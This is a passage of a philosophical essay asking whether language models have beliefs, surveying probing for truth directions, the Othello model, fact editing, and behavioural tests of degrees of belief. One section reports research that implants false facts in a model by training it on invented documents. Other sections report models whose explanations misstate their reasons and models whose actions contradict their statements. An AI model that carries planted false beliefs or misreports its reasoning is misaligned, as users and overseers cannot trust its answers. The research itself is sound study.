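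He also says that if Ramsey's definition is right, few clear proponents of eliminativism remain, and Feyerabend, Quine, Rorty and Stich are not among them. He bases this on his reading of their work, not on a survey of what philosophers think now. Rosenberg still denies that brain states have content, and Paul Churchland's 1989 description of folk psychology's ontology as "chimerical" sounds like more than advice about method. Tümkaya (2022), in *In defence of Churchland-style eliminative materialism*, had himself concluded that the Churchlands' position survives most criticisms.

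Tümkaya has a good case about the history, since Churchland's official conclusion in 1981 was conditional. But a shortage of defenders doesn't show that Ramsey has defined the view incorrectly. Hardly anyone now defends the phlogiston theory, but it is still a theory about what exists. Many opponents of eliminativism could also follow the method Tümkaya describes. Horgan and Woodward, for example, could agree to stop positing beliefs if a better theory had no place for them. They disagree with Churchland about how likely that is, and we can't state this disagreement without the claim about what exists that Ramsey puts at the centre of the view.

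## Belief-like states inside language models

Network A, which Ramsey and colleagues built to illustrate the 1990 argument from connectionism, had 21 units and learned 16 sentences. A large language model is also a connectionist network, but it has billions of connections and learns by predicting the next word, or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. Training adjusts the connections' weights, which together store what the model has learned. When the model processes a text, the weights produce temporary patterns of activity called activations. A probe is a separate, simple classifier that researchers train to detect some property from the activations, such as whether the sentence is true.

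Engineers didn't design language models to imitate human memory, so no discovery about them can settle whether people have beliefs. But the 1990 argument also implies that a distributed network can't have beliefs, because it has no states that are contentful, causally active and functionally discrete all at once. That claim is easier to test on a language model than on a brain, since researchers with a copy of the model can read and change every weight and activation.

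### Logging a system's attitudes

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers proposes a research programme for finding propositional attitudes in AI systems. Researchers have already looked for concepts in these systems. In 2024, one team found a pattern in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to text and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they strengthened the pattern, the model mentioned the bridge constantly.

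Chalmers argues that knowing which concepts are active in a system isn't enough to tell what it believes or wants. The concepts of killing and of humans could be active whether the system represented "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Knowing which proposition it represents isn't enough either, since a system that believes a war has started is very different from one that has a war as its goal.

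Chalmers calls the long-term task "thought logging". A thought logger would take a full description of an AI system's workings and list the system's attitudes over time. In his example, the log of a chess-playing system records the goal of winning, an 80 per cent confident judgment that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move. This sequence follows Churchland's law of action. No log could be complete, because a system that believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*, so Chalmers suggests recording only active judgments or only the most important attitudes.

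Chalmers expects to find active judgments in a network's activations and lasting beliefs in its weights. Ramsey and colleagues had already objected that activation patterns are too short-lived to be beliefs, so evidence about activations mainly helps show whether a model makes something like judgments. We also need evidence about the weights to learn whether it has lasting beliefs.

An ideal log would also record reasons, by linking each attitude to the earlier ones that helped produce it. It would show whether Inspector Clouseau's belief about the hotel, his belief about the train or both led him to conclude that the butler was lying. According to the 1990 argument, a distributed network contains no such fact to record. Chalmers thinks a connectionist system can have propositional attitudes even if it isn't built around them, but he mentions the 1990 paper only as an opposing view and doesn't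 answer it.

In response to the Churchlands, Chalmers agrees that belief and desire may be crude categories, and he expects researchers to develop better ones, which he calls "generalized propositional attitudes". These include a mouse's map-like representations of places and even a thermostat's representation of the temperature. Paul Churchland could accept much of this, since he also thought that brains represent the world with something like maps. A log of an AI system's generalized attitudes could therefore succeed without showing that the system has beliefs of the kind Churchland denied.

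### Four conditions for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask what would make it useful to call an internal state of a language model a belief. Economists can find out what people believe by offering them bets, but a language model can't collect its winnings. Herrmann and Levinstein also thought that models did too little for their behaviour to reveal stable beliefs. That is less true now that models operate software and send e-mails, but it is still much easier to look inside a model than inside a person. They propose four conditions:

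| Condition | What it requires | How a candidate state could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It is mostly right about things the model should have learned | It marks "Paris is in France" as false |
| Coherence | It fits together across rewordings and logical combinations | It marks both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true |
| Uniformity | Researchers can read it in the same way whatever the subject | Their method works for cities but not for numbers |
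| Use | The model relies on it to produce its output | Changing it makes no difference to what the model writes |

A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree. The accuracy condition allows for some false beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein start with easy truths because true beliefs would help explain why the model performs well, and because someone interpreting an unknown language also starts with obvious matters, such as whether it is raining. They require uniformity partly because it makes beliefs easier to study. If a model kept track of the truth about cities in one way and about numbers in another, they would say it had beliefs in some sense, but no single internal representation of truth.

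None of the four conditions requires functional discreteness. A model could mark every sentence it processes as true or false, in the same way each time, and use the mark in producing its output. This would be a little like having a belief box, but the model might still be unable to lose the information about Clouseau's hotel while keeping the information about his train.

### Probes for truth

Most recent studies use linear probes. Given the list of activations *h* that a sentence produces at some layer of the model, a linear probe calculates

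*p* = *f*(*w* · (*h* − *m*)),

where *m* is the average of such lists for the training sentences and *w* is a list of numbers that the probe learns. The dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results, and *f* squeezes the total between 0 and 1, as it did in Network A. If *p* is high for true sentences and low for false ones, researchers call *w* a "truth direction".

Network A's output unit did almost the same calculation, and Ramsey and colleagues still denied that the network contained beliefs. They trained Network A to separate true sentences from false ones, whereas a language model first learns only to predict text, so a truth direction is more surprising in a language model. But finding one there doesn't answer their argument.

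It is also hard to be sure that a probe detects truth. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that were highly accurate on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, about the same as guessing. The probes had presumably learned something that correlated with truth in the original sentences. Negations are easy to add, but other properties are harder to separate from truth. For example, almost any sentence that researchers can confidently label as true is also easy to verify online.

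Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, show that the result depends on which layer one probes. They tested four models on nine kinds of statement, and report most fully on Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. From the fourth layer onwards, probes trained on simple statements about city locations were almost perfect on similar statements. On negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", probes from layers 4 to 10 nearly always scored false statements above true ones. A probe that had learned only whether the city and the country belong together would make the same mistake. Probes from the middle layers handled both kinds of statement well.

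The probes did much worse when the model had to work something out, as with statements like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund" and equations like "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13". Truth directions for these appeared in later layers and were less stable. This counts against uniformity only if the model had worked out the answers, since someone who can't do a sum in her head may have no belief about the result.

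Poulis and colleagues also found that telling the model to assess whether a statement is correct changed the truth directions and could make probes for factual statements generalize better. So the probes may partly detect a judgment that the model makes because someone asked for one.

Other studies disagree about how general truth directions are. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes trained on one task usually failed on others in three models, and probes for different tasks relied on almost entirely different parts of the activations. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that more capable models represented truth more consistently across negation. Poulis and colleagues describe its probes as generalizing well across simple logical changes but less well to harder sets of questions. The four models Poulis and colleagues tested and the three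 in the first study are small by current standards, so probes may do better on the strongest models.

### A board inside a network

Truth directions show how a model might mark sentences in general, but they don't identify particular beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, discuss an experiment that comes closer. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. The model learned to produce mostly legal moves. Using probes on its activations, the researchers could then identify whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent.

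The researchers also changed the activations. If they altered a pattern that the probe read as a black tile on square e4 so that it read as white, the model chose moves that suited a white tile there. This comes close to what Ramsey and colleagues said a distributed network couldn't do. The state is about one square, researchers can change it separately, and it affects what the model does next. But it lasts only while the model is processing the current game, so it is more like a player's awareness of the board than a lasting belief.

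In 2024, Feng and colleagues extended the method to ordinary sentences. They used one probe for names, another for countries, and a third for whatever in the activations connects a name with a country. Together, the probes could recover propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". Chalmers finds this suggestive, though he notes that the method still works only within narrow limits.

Goldstein and Levinstein use studies of this kind to argue that language models represent the world. They examine five conditions taken from philosophical theories of representation and conclude that models meet all of them:

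- The model's internal states carry information about the world, as the success of probes suggests.
- These states help to produce its behaviour, since changing them changes its output.
- Its reasoning with them follows patterns familiar from folk psychology.
- Their structure mirrors the structure of what they represent, as studies of colour and direction have found.
- They result from a process of selection, which in this case is training.

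Some critics object that a language model only predicts words. Herrmann and Levinstein answer that natural selection favoured reproduction rather than true belief, yet people came to track the truth about many things. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call the critics' argument the "redescription fallacy" because it treats what a system was trained to do as a complete description of what it does.

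Millière and Buckner also report later research suggesting that the Othello model worked out the board using a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single consistent method. These heuristics were a large collection of separate rules that sometimes conflicted but together usually gave the right answer. The result of the experiment with the tiles still holds, but the model's representation of the board seems less tidy than the probes suggest.

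Goldstein and Levinstein think that having beliefs requires stable dispositions to act in pursuit of goals, as well as representations. They find the evidence that language models have such dispositions suggestive but inconclusive. Churchland could accept four of their five conditions without giving up eliminativism. He would object to the remaining one, that a model's reasoning follows the patterns of folk psychology, because he doubted that even human thinking does.

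### Changing one stored fact

The activations in the Othello model disappear when the game ends. To find out whether a language model has anything like Henry's lasting belief about the car keys, researchers have to change its weights. A successful change should leave unrelated information alone but affect whatever follows from the new fact. For example, someone who planned to visit the Eiffel Tower and learned that it had moved to Rome would book a flight to Rome instead of Paris.

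In 2022, Meng and colleagues looked for the activations that lead a language model called GPT-J to recall a fact. Given the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", the model continued with "Paris". They disrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" until the model no longer produced "Paris", then restored the original activations in different places to see which ones brought it back. Apart from activations just before the output, those in a middle layer had the largest effect. Researchers can then adjust the weights at that layer so that the model outputs "Rome" instead. Chalmers reports that an edited model also generated advice to fly to Rome to see the tower.

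But the change worked in only one direction. Given "Rome has a tower called", the model did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". People can have similar trouble. Someone might be able to name the capital of Mongolia but not say which country Ulaanbaatar is in until reminded. They would usually recognize the right answer, though, and it is less clear that the edited model had a single piece of information it could use in both directions.

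Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how far such changes spread. They gave Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model, 24 false facts, usually one at a time, and compared three ways of doing it:

- They put a persuasive description of the false fact in the model's instructions.
- They edited the weights directly with a recent method called AlphaEdit.
- They trained the model further on 40,000 invented documents that treated the false fact as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

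One false fact was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. In some tests, the researchers didn't mention this but asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety procedures in a bakery, or estimate how much a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. Another language model then judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one.

The direct edits did badly, often changing one consequence of a fact without changing others. The instructions affected answers to related questions, but the model often abandoned the false fact when the researchers challenged it. Training on documents worked best. It also changed answers to related questions, and the model usually kept to the false fact after a second model had argued against it for four turns. When measured with probes, the model's representations of the new information closely resembled those of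 information from its original training.

Training on documents often failed to implant obvious falsehoods, such as that gravity weakens with the cube of distance. One model used this false law to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. This is a little like Schwitzgebel's Juliet, whose considered statements and unguarded reactions suggest different beliefs. Slocum and colleagues may have missed other mixed cases because they left out answers that the judge found ambiguous.

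The poor results for direct editing don't show that single facts are impossible to change. AlphaEdit works on short statements, so the researchers had to break each detailed story into separate sentences before implanting it. Training on invented documents succeeded, but this is limited evidence for functional discreteness because each set of documents taught the model a whole story with many supporting details. When trained without ordinary web pages and a marker at the start of each invented document, the model tended to bring up the false fact in answer to unrelated questions.

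With these precautions, the researchers could often add a false fact that the model used where it was relevant without mentioning it everywhere else. This is roughly what we would expect if people's beliefs were discrete in Clark's sense, which concerns what the whole person would do. Ramsey and colleagues required more than this for a belief to be discrete. The training changed many weights at once, as it did when they produced Network B, and nobody has identified any part of the change as the belief about cakes. We also can't tell from the tests whether the model used one stored fact and not another when both would have led it to the same answer, which was the question in the Clouseau example.

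### Friedman and Duede on the need for behaviour

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that internal methods are too fragile to establish that a model has beliefs without a careful study of its behaviour. One reason they give is that the findings depend on the categories researchers use. In the Othello model, for instance, probes gave very different results when researchers classified squares as "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". Similarly, a probe for truth may have found what experts widely believe, or what seems reasonable, rather than truth.

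They also doubt that probes can tell belief from acceptance. To accept something, in Michael Bratman's sense, is to treat it as a good enough basis for action, whether or not one believes it. A builder planning her budget may accept that materials will cost the highest likely price, though she believes they will cost less. Both states influence what she does, and both have to fit with her other plans. Changing the situation can separate them. If a friend asks her to bet on the price, she will go by her belief, which depends on the evidence, not the practical stakes. A probe that detects only whether a model treats something as true would not reveal this difference.

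Some philosophers think people's beliefs are fragmented, so that different situations bring out different ones. If a model's beliefs were fragmented too, a probe trained in one setting might misrepresent what the model believes in others.

Friedman and Duede compare this with a debate in neuroscience. Some weakly electric fish change their electrical signals when they meet to avoid interfering with each other's ability to sense objects. Researchers had studied the fish's responses using signals that reached the whole body. When they watched the fish catch prey, they realized that signals from prey reach a much smaller area. They then tested the fish with local signals and discovered a filtering mechanism they had missed.

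The researchers learned what to look for by watching the fish, but they still had to investigate the mechanism to find the filter. Friedman and Duede don't reject internal methods. Researchers could train probes in situations with different stakes, though designing suitable tests would take work. We would also have to look inside a system to answer some questions about belief, because behaviour isn't enough. Two systems could act alike even if one were like Egan's remote-controlled robot, and two versions of Clouseau could reach the same conclusion from different beliefs.

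### Agents that keep notes in English

Some AI systems store information outside the model's weights in a form that anyone can read. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) discusses "language agents", which combine a language model with files and a program that determines how the model uses them. Its main examples are characters that Park and colleagues created in 2023 for a simulated town called Smallville. Each character has a file of English sentences recording what it has observed. The program uses the language model to choose the important and relevant sentences, draw general conclusions from them, and write a plan for the next day. It then adds the conclusions and plans to the file.

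One character's description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. The character invited the other residents and asked what activities they would like, and the plans for the party gradually developed.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that a language agent believes something if its file contains a sentence stating it. These sentences have content and affect what the agent does, and the usual generalizations about belief and desire can explain its behaviour. These are Fodor's conditions for a theory to posit beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that language agents satisfy the language of thought hypothesis, and that "their language of thought is English!"

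Suppose Clouseau were an agent of this kind, with one note that the hotel is closed and another that the morning train no longer runs. We could delete the note about the hotel without changing the note about the train. If the program retrieved only the note about the train before he concluded that the butler was lying, then that was the note he used. The notes are therefore functionally discrete in both ways that Ramsey and colleagues required.

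But if the program retrieved both notes, both would go into the language model, and we would again have to ask what happened inside a distributed network. Asking the model might not help. Chalmers cites 2023 research in which models' step-by-step explanations often misstated the reasons for their answers, much as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers misstated the reasons for their choices.

The notes also contain only a small part of the information that guides the agent. A Smallville character can plan a party without a note saying that guests need to know the date, because the language model has that information in its weights. And if the agent has a note saying that Paris is in France, deleting it will probably not change what the agent does. So even if the notes are beliefs, we still need to know whether the weights contain beliefs too.

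These notes also differ from Fodor's language of thought. He expected psychologists to replace the little man who reads the instructions with simpler mechanisms, but in a language agent the reader is a language model that already has to understand English. They help explain how the agent remembers what happened yesterday, but not how it understands the notes.

Engineers can build a language agent that keeps functionally discrete notes, but this doesn't count against the 1990 argument, because the notes aren't stored in a distributed network. A language model on its own could provide a counterexample. Researchers would have to show that they can add or remove one lasting piece of information in its weights, and that they can tell when the model is using that piece and not another. They have done something similar for a model's representations of Othello tiles, which exist only during a game,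 but not yet for lasting information.

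## Belief attributions based on what language models do

People judge what others believe by what they say and do, without inspecting their brains, and they can judge a language model in the same way. Interpretivists such as Dennett think this is the right method. To apply it, we need to know how well attributing beliefs to a language model predicts what it does.

### Sixteen questions about one patient

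Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, devised a test for whether a model has something like degrees of belief. Suppose a model reads a patient's age, weight and medical history. If it has something like a degree of belief that she has kidney disease, a single number should be enough to predict its answers to many different questions about her, including questions about what to do. If its answers are inconsistent with one another, no single number will predict them.

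They tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three settings:

- Medicine: the model judged whether people from a US health survey had chronic kidney disease.
- Werewolf: in this game, some players are secretly werewolves and the others try to identify them. The model read a transcript from one player's point of view and judged whether another player was a werewolf.
- Social science: the model read about two versions of a survey and predicted which would produce the higher average answer.

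They asked 16 questions about each case. Three were about likelihood, and asked for a numerical probability, a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and a choice among five ranges. The other 13 asked for a decision. One of these was simply whether to screen the patient, for example, and the remaining 12 presented four standards of evidence in three different ways. Here is one standard in all three versions:

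- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 10 per cent.
- Decide whether to screen, given that missing a case costs nine times as much as screening a healthy person.
- Accept or decline a bet that gains nine points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise.

Someone who thinks the probability is *z* should expect to gain 9*z* − (1 − *z*) points from the bet, which is positive when *z* is above 0.1. If she thinks the probability is 15 per cent, she should therefore say yes to all three. If a win earned only four points, the threshold would be 20 per cent and she should decline.

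Smolin and Wilder treated *z* as a hidden number that differs from case to case, and assumed that it affects each yes-or-no decision in a simple way:

log odds of "yes" = *a* + *b* × log odds of *z*

The log odds of a probability *z* are log(*z*/(1 − *z*)). Each question has its own *a* and *b*, and *b* is positive, so a higher *z* always makes "yes" more likely. The model is equally likely to say yes or no when the log odds of *z* equal −*a*/*b*, which gives its actual threshold for that question. The researchers estimated *a* and *b* from one set of cases. For new cases, they estimated *z* from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also estimated *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the likelihood answers.

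For highly capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and accounted for roughly 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. The predictions were much less accurate for less capable models. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve them. For the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

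The researchers also fitted their equation to two settings and two ways of presenting the standard, then applied it to the third setting and the third presentation. Its predictions remained highly accurate for the most capable models.

Weaker models often applied different standards when the wording changed. Many needed a higher *z* to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that was worded differently. In a detailed comparison with Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 32B, GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three, came closest to the standards in its instructions.

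Smolin and Wilder conclude that "early" models are not necessarily worth describing as believers, while highly capable ones are. Some of the "early" models are small rather than old, so the comparison is between less and more capable models. Smolin and Wilder also suggest that even the weaker models have degrees of belief, though these models don't consistently express them as probabilities. This makes the difference between the two groups look like a matter of degree.

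In 1983, Stich took folk psychology to require that the same beliefs guide what people say and what they do. In these tasks, the strongest models nearly meet that requirement. But most of the prompts told the model to write out its reasoning before answering, so it may have calculated a new probability each time and then applied the standard. In that case, its consistency shows that it repeats a calculation reliably, not that it has a lasting belief. A simple risk calculator that computed one score and based every answer on it would also do very well.

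Smolin and Wilder say that their claim is only about prediction, and that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. They also note that they tested only single decisions, not longer tasks.

### Arguments that try to explain the behaviour away

Many sceptics think that a model's behaviour, however impressive, is poor evidence of a mind. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues 2025) examines two common ways of arguing for this view.

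The robustness strategy, as they call it, starts from a model's failures. If a student does well on her own tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's, the tutor will suspect she has memorized the answers. Similarly, a model that had some ability should succeed at all tasks for which that ability is enough. If it fails at some of them, we have less reason to think the ability explains its successes.

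One of their examples is an old riddle. A father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon says of the injured boy, "I can't operate on him, because he is my son." The usual version doesn't state the surgeon's sex, and the expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models kept giving this answer even when the riddle stated that the mother had died in the crash.

Grzankowski and colleagues reply that people make similar mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's, and nobody concludes from this that they can't reason. A failure can also have a more superficial cause, as when models miscounted the letter *r* in "strawberry" because they receive words in chunks, not letter by letter.

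It is also unclear how closely a state must resemble human belief to count as a belief. People usually feel uncomfortable when evidence goes against what they believe. If this discomfort is part of what belief is, models probably have no beliefs, but on Dennett's account even a chess computer may have some.

These replies show that a few failures prove little, but they don't justify attributing beliefs to a model that fails systematically. Smolin and Wilder's weaker models did worse across many questions, so it is reasonable to be less confident in attributing beliefs to them.

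The other approach, the etiological strategy, appeals to how a model works or how developers trained it. One version holds that beliefs are superfluous because the model is only predicting the next word. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that this argument works only if the two explanations compete and the one without beliefs is better. Most people accept that we can explain why someone reaches for a glass by citing either her neurons or her thirst. Predicting words also doesn't exclude reasoning, since a model may have to reason to complete "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is". And "it is predicting the next word" fits any output, so we can't use it to predict what the model will do.

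Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, also reject this argument. They ask critics to apply the same standards to people and models, but they don't argue that models think.

Another version holds that a model's training history rules out mental states altogether. In 2021, Emily Bender and colleagues argued that language models produce text without communicative intent, partly because their training never involved sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that a model might learn to represent people's states of mind from their writing, or from the human feedback used in later training. They add that cognitive scientists still disagree about what a mind requires.

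They find one debunking argument more plausible. Models learn from many human descriptions of conscious experience, which may fully explain why they produce such descriptions. This argument applies less easily to the link between a model's probabilities and its decisions.

According to Grzankowski and colleagues, anyone who argues that beliefs are superfluous in models must either accept the same argument about people or explain the difference. An eliminativist would gladly deny that people have beliefs, but Churchland's argument was that folk psychology is a poor theory with a bad record, not simply that neurons can explain behaviour too. To use his argument against beliefs in models, a critic would have to show that attributing beliefs to them also works badly. Smolin and Wilder's results count against that claim, at least for the strongest models and for decisions of the kind they studied.

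Grzankowski and colleagues defend "modest inflationism", the view that we may attribute a mental state to a model if the model meets the conditions of some plausible and undemanding account of that state. Their example is Fodor's account, which requires an inner state with the right content and the causal role that folk psychology gives to beliefs. They suggest that such a state would be genuinely mental even if human belief involves more. Churchland would object to the causal role because he doubts that anything in people plays that role.

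### Shevlin's three frameworks

Henry Shevlin, one of Grzankowski's co-authors, separates the question of whether models have mental states from the question of whether people should talk as if they do. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, distinguishes these views:

| Framework | Do language models have beliefs? | Is it appropriate to attribute beliefs to them? |
|---|---|---|
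| Mindless machines | No | No |
| Mere roleplayers | No | Yes, much as we do with characters in fiction |
| Minimal cognitive agents | Perhaps, in a limited and graded sense | Yes, within limits |

He finds the roleplay view useful for some of the stranger things models say. Anthropic once had a Claude model run a vending machine in its offices, and the model announced that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. We can treat this announcement as fitting a role the model was playing, not as evidence of what it believed.

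But Shevlin thinks the comparison with acting is incomplete. When an actor plays an angry character, the actor's own intentions explain the performance. If a model has no beliefs or intentions, something else must explain why it plays its role so consistently while it takes in new information and works with other systems. An eliminativist mental fictionalist could answer that human actors have no intentions either, and that talk of them is just another useful story, but she would then have to explain why the story works so well for both actors and models.

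Shevlin prefers the third framework, and supports it with a distinction between "deep" and "shallow" concepts. Deep concepts depend on how something works inside, and shallow ones mostly don't. He points out that we say aeroplanes fly, although they don't fly as birds do, but we don't say submarines swim. He thinks nausea is a deep concept, tied to particular bodily processes, while belief is relatively shallow.

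Fodor would disagree, since he thought beliefs require representations with a particular inner structure. Shevlin suggests that the right account may depend on what we want to explain. Insects and vertebrates detect light with different kinds of cell. A biologist who studies only vertebrate vision will treat the vertebrate kind as essential to vision, but one who studies vision in all animals won't. Psychologists might likewise use one concept for human belief and a broader one for what people and language models have in common.

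To keep the broader concept from covering too much, Shevlin proposes that states can be more or less like beliefs in several respects, such as how they respond to evidence, how freely they combine in reasoning and how much emotion they involve. These respects could distinguish a language model from a chess computer or a risk calculator, whose states concern only one subject. They would also distinguish models from people, who can learn something once and remember it for years.

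Shevlin leaves aside consciousness and the question of what gives a state its content. That makes the frameworks easier to compare, but someone who thinks nothing has content will reject the third from the start.

### Artificial gold

Churchland ended his story about alchemy by comparing the search for artificial intelligence with the alchemists' search for artificial gold. He thought both aims were worthy. Physicists can now make tiny amounts of real gold, and he expected that people would eventually make real intelligence. But the alchemists had tried to reproduce gold's surface properties without understanding what produces them. Churchland warned that reproducing the outward signs of intelligence might also be the wrong way to produce the real thing, and that scientists might first have to discover the natural kind behind those signs.

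Smolin and Wilder measured outward signs, since their *z* summarizes a pattern in a model's answers, whatever produces it. Predicting answers in an unfamiliar setting is a harder test than checking a few familiar ones, much as weighing a bar of metal tells us more than looking at its colour. But a gold-plated tungsten bar has the right colour and almost the right density. Churchland's warning applies to anyone who concludes from these results that models contain the same kind of state that guides people. Smolin and Wilder don't conclude this, and say that models may produce the pattern in a different way.

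The warning gives less support to the claim that people have real beliefs and models have fake ones. Churchland was talking about intelligence, which he thought was real, but he doubted that belief was a natural kind. If he was right, a model's beliefs can't be counterfeit, because there are no real ones to imitate. Fodor thought that people have beliefs, so he could call a model's beliefs fake, but he would need to look inside the model to support that claim.

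Language models also differ from the programs that Churchland could have had in mind in 1981. Developers train a network, which develops inner states that nobody specified, rather than assembling the signs of intelligence one by one. If the brain is a network, as Churchland later held, a language model might have more in common with it than a program made of explicit rules does, though the model and the brain still differ in many ways.

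### What eliminativism and Stich's retreat imply

If folk psychology is false of people, a model's failure to fit it doesn't set the model apart from them. A weak model may accept a bet worded one way and refuse an equivalent bet worded another way, but people do this too. An eliminativist can't say that people have beliefs and models only seem to. She can still say that people and models are very different, but she must describe the difference in other terms, such as how they learn or what they can do.

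Folk psychology might be truer of some AI systems than of people. Churchland thought beliefs differed from chairs because people make chairs to a specification, and nobody makes brains that way. But engineers can build an AI system to fit the concept of belief. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini observe that the notes language agents keep in English are meant to function as folk psychology says beliefs do. Developers could also train a model until its decisions match the probabilities it states. Churchland's evidence about brains would not show that such systems lack beliefs, though he could still say that the folk description of them is superficial.

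Stich's 1983 account, on which we attribute beliefs by comparing other people's states with our own, gives a different reason for caution. Unlike Mrs. T, a language model that says McKinley was assassinated can usually explain what an assassination is and add that he is dead, so in that respect it resembles us more than she did. But it learned these things from text, and philosophers disagree about whether its words refer to McKinley.

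Which similarities matter depends on the context. Someone checking facts for a quiz may say that the model believes McKinley was assassinated, while someone studying how children learn about death may hesitate. The more ways a system differs from us, the fewer contexts there will be in which the attribution is clearly right or wrong. This depends little on how capable the system is. A brilliant system that thought in a very unfamiliar way could be harder to describe than a mediocre one that thought like us. Smolin and Wilder found that belief attributions worked better for more capable models, but their tasks rewarded a familiar kind of reasoning about probability.

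It can also be unclear what we are comparing with ourselves when we attribute a belief to a model. Smolin and Wilder had two models start reasoning about the same case several times, then asked for several probabilities after each start. About half the variation in a model's answers to a case depended on which start it had written. A model may therefore have a belief in one conversation without having it in general.

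Shevlin's proposal that belief varies in several respects is close to this account. Stich thought in 1983 that such variation made belief unsuitable for science, but Shevlin thinks that specifying those respects could make the concept more useful.

On Stich's later view, a theory of what "belief" refers to won't settle whether language models have beliefs. One philosopher might say that the word refers to an inner state that people have and models lack. Another might say that it refers to whatever plays a certain role, and that something in models plays it. To draw a conclusion about beliefs themselves, both would still need the disquotation principle, which Bishop and Stich thought nobody had justified for such theories.

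Grzankowski and colleagues come close to an argument of this kind. They treat people's readiness to attribute beliefs to models as evidence about what mental words mean, and suggest that scientists look for a kind that fits this usage. They compare this to the way everyday use of "plant" helps biologists pick out green plants in general instead of a narrower group. Stich could reply that this shows how people use the word "belief" but not what is going on in the models.

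In 1996, Stich expected people to settle such questions partly for practical and political reasons. Some of those reasons already apply to language models. Smolin and Wilder point out that deceiving someone means knowingly misleading them, so tests of whether a model is lying assume that it has beliefs. If courts held companies responsible for deceptive models, the companies would have a motive to deny that their models believe anything. Deciding whether models have beliefs would not change how well their statements match their actions.

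### Saying one thing and doing another

Suppose a language model controls a character in a text-based maze. When someone asks about the north door, the model says it is locked. When told to leave as quickly as possible, the model ignores an open door to the east and tries to go through the north door. It states *p*, that the north door is locked, but acts as though *p* were false.

Researchers have found less dramatic mismatches. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability of a diagnosis and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. If the stated probability reflected all the information available to the model, its decisions should not help predict who is ill among patients with the same stated probability. They did help, so the models were using information that their reports left out. The discrepancies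 were small for the strongest models.

In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models moving through simple grid worlds. They found that the models often represented task-relevant information more reliably than their behaviour reflected it.

An eliminativist would say that the model in the maze believes neither that the door is locked nor that it is open. She would want to know which processes produced the answer, which produced the movement, and why the two conflicted. The Stich of 1983 might have seen the model as a clearer example of the separate systems for speech and action that he suspected in the insomnia study. But even if the model has two such systems, this is no evidence that people do.

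An interpretivist would look at what else the model does. If it normally avoids doors that it describes as locked, she can say that it believes the north door is locked and that this move was a lapse. If it then takes out a key, she can say that it believes the door is locked and intends to unlock it. But if its statements about doors never help predict where it goes, and its movements follow a different pattern, she might attribute beliefs based on the movements and conclude that the statements don't express beliefs. If two interpretations predict the model equally well, she may have to accept that there is no fact about which is right.

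A defender of discrete inner beliefs would expect the model's internal states to determine what it believes. The model might have a state with the content that the door is locked, which it used when answering but not when moving. It might also have a second state with the opposite content. Okcu and colleagues' results are consistent with a model having the right information and failing to use it, but they don't show that this information is a belief. When the researchers inserted the beginning of the model's reasoning from another decision and forced it to act, its action followed the inserted reasoning. Editing its activations while it reasoned gave them only limited control over its actions.

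The defender's question would be easier to answer if the model were part of a language agent that kept notes. Suppose its notes included "The north door is locked", and the program retrieved this sentence when someone asked about the door but not when the agent chose its move. On Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's view, the agent believed all along that the door was locked, and tried the door because it didn't use that belief.
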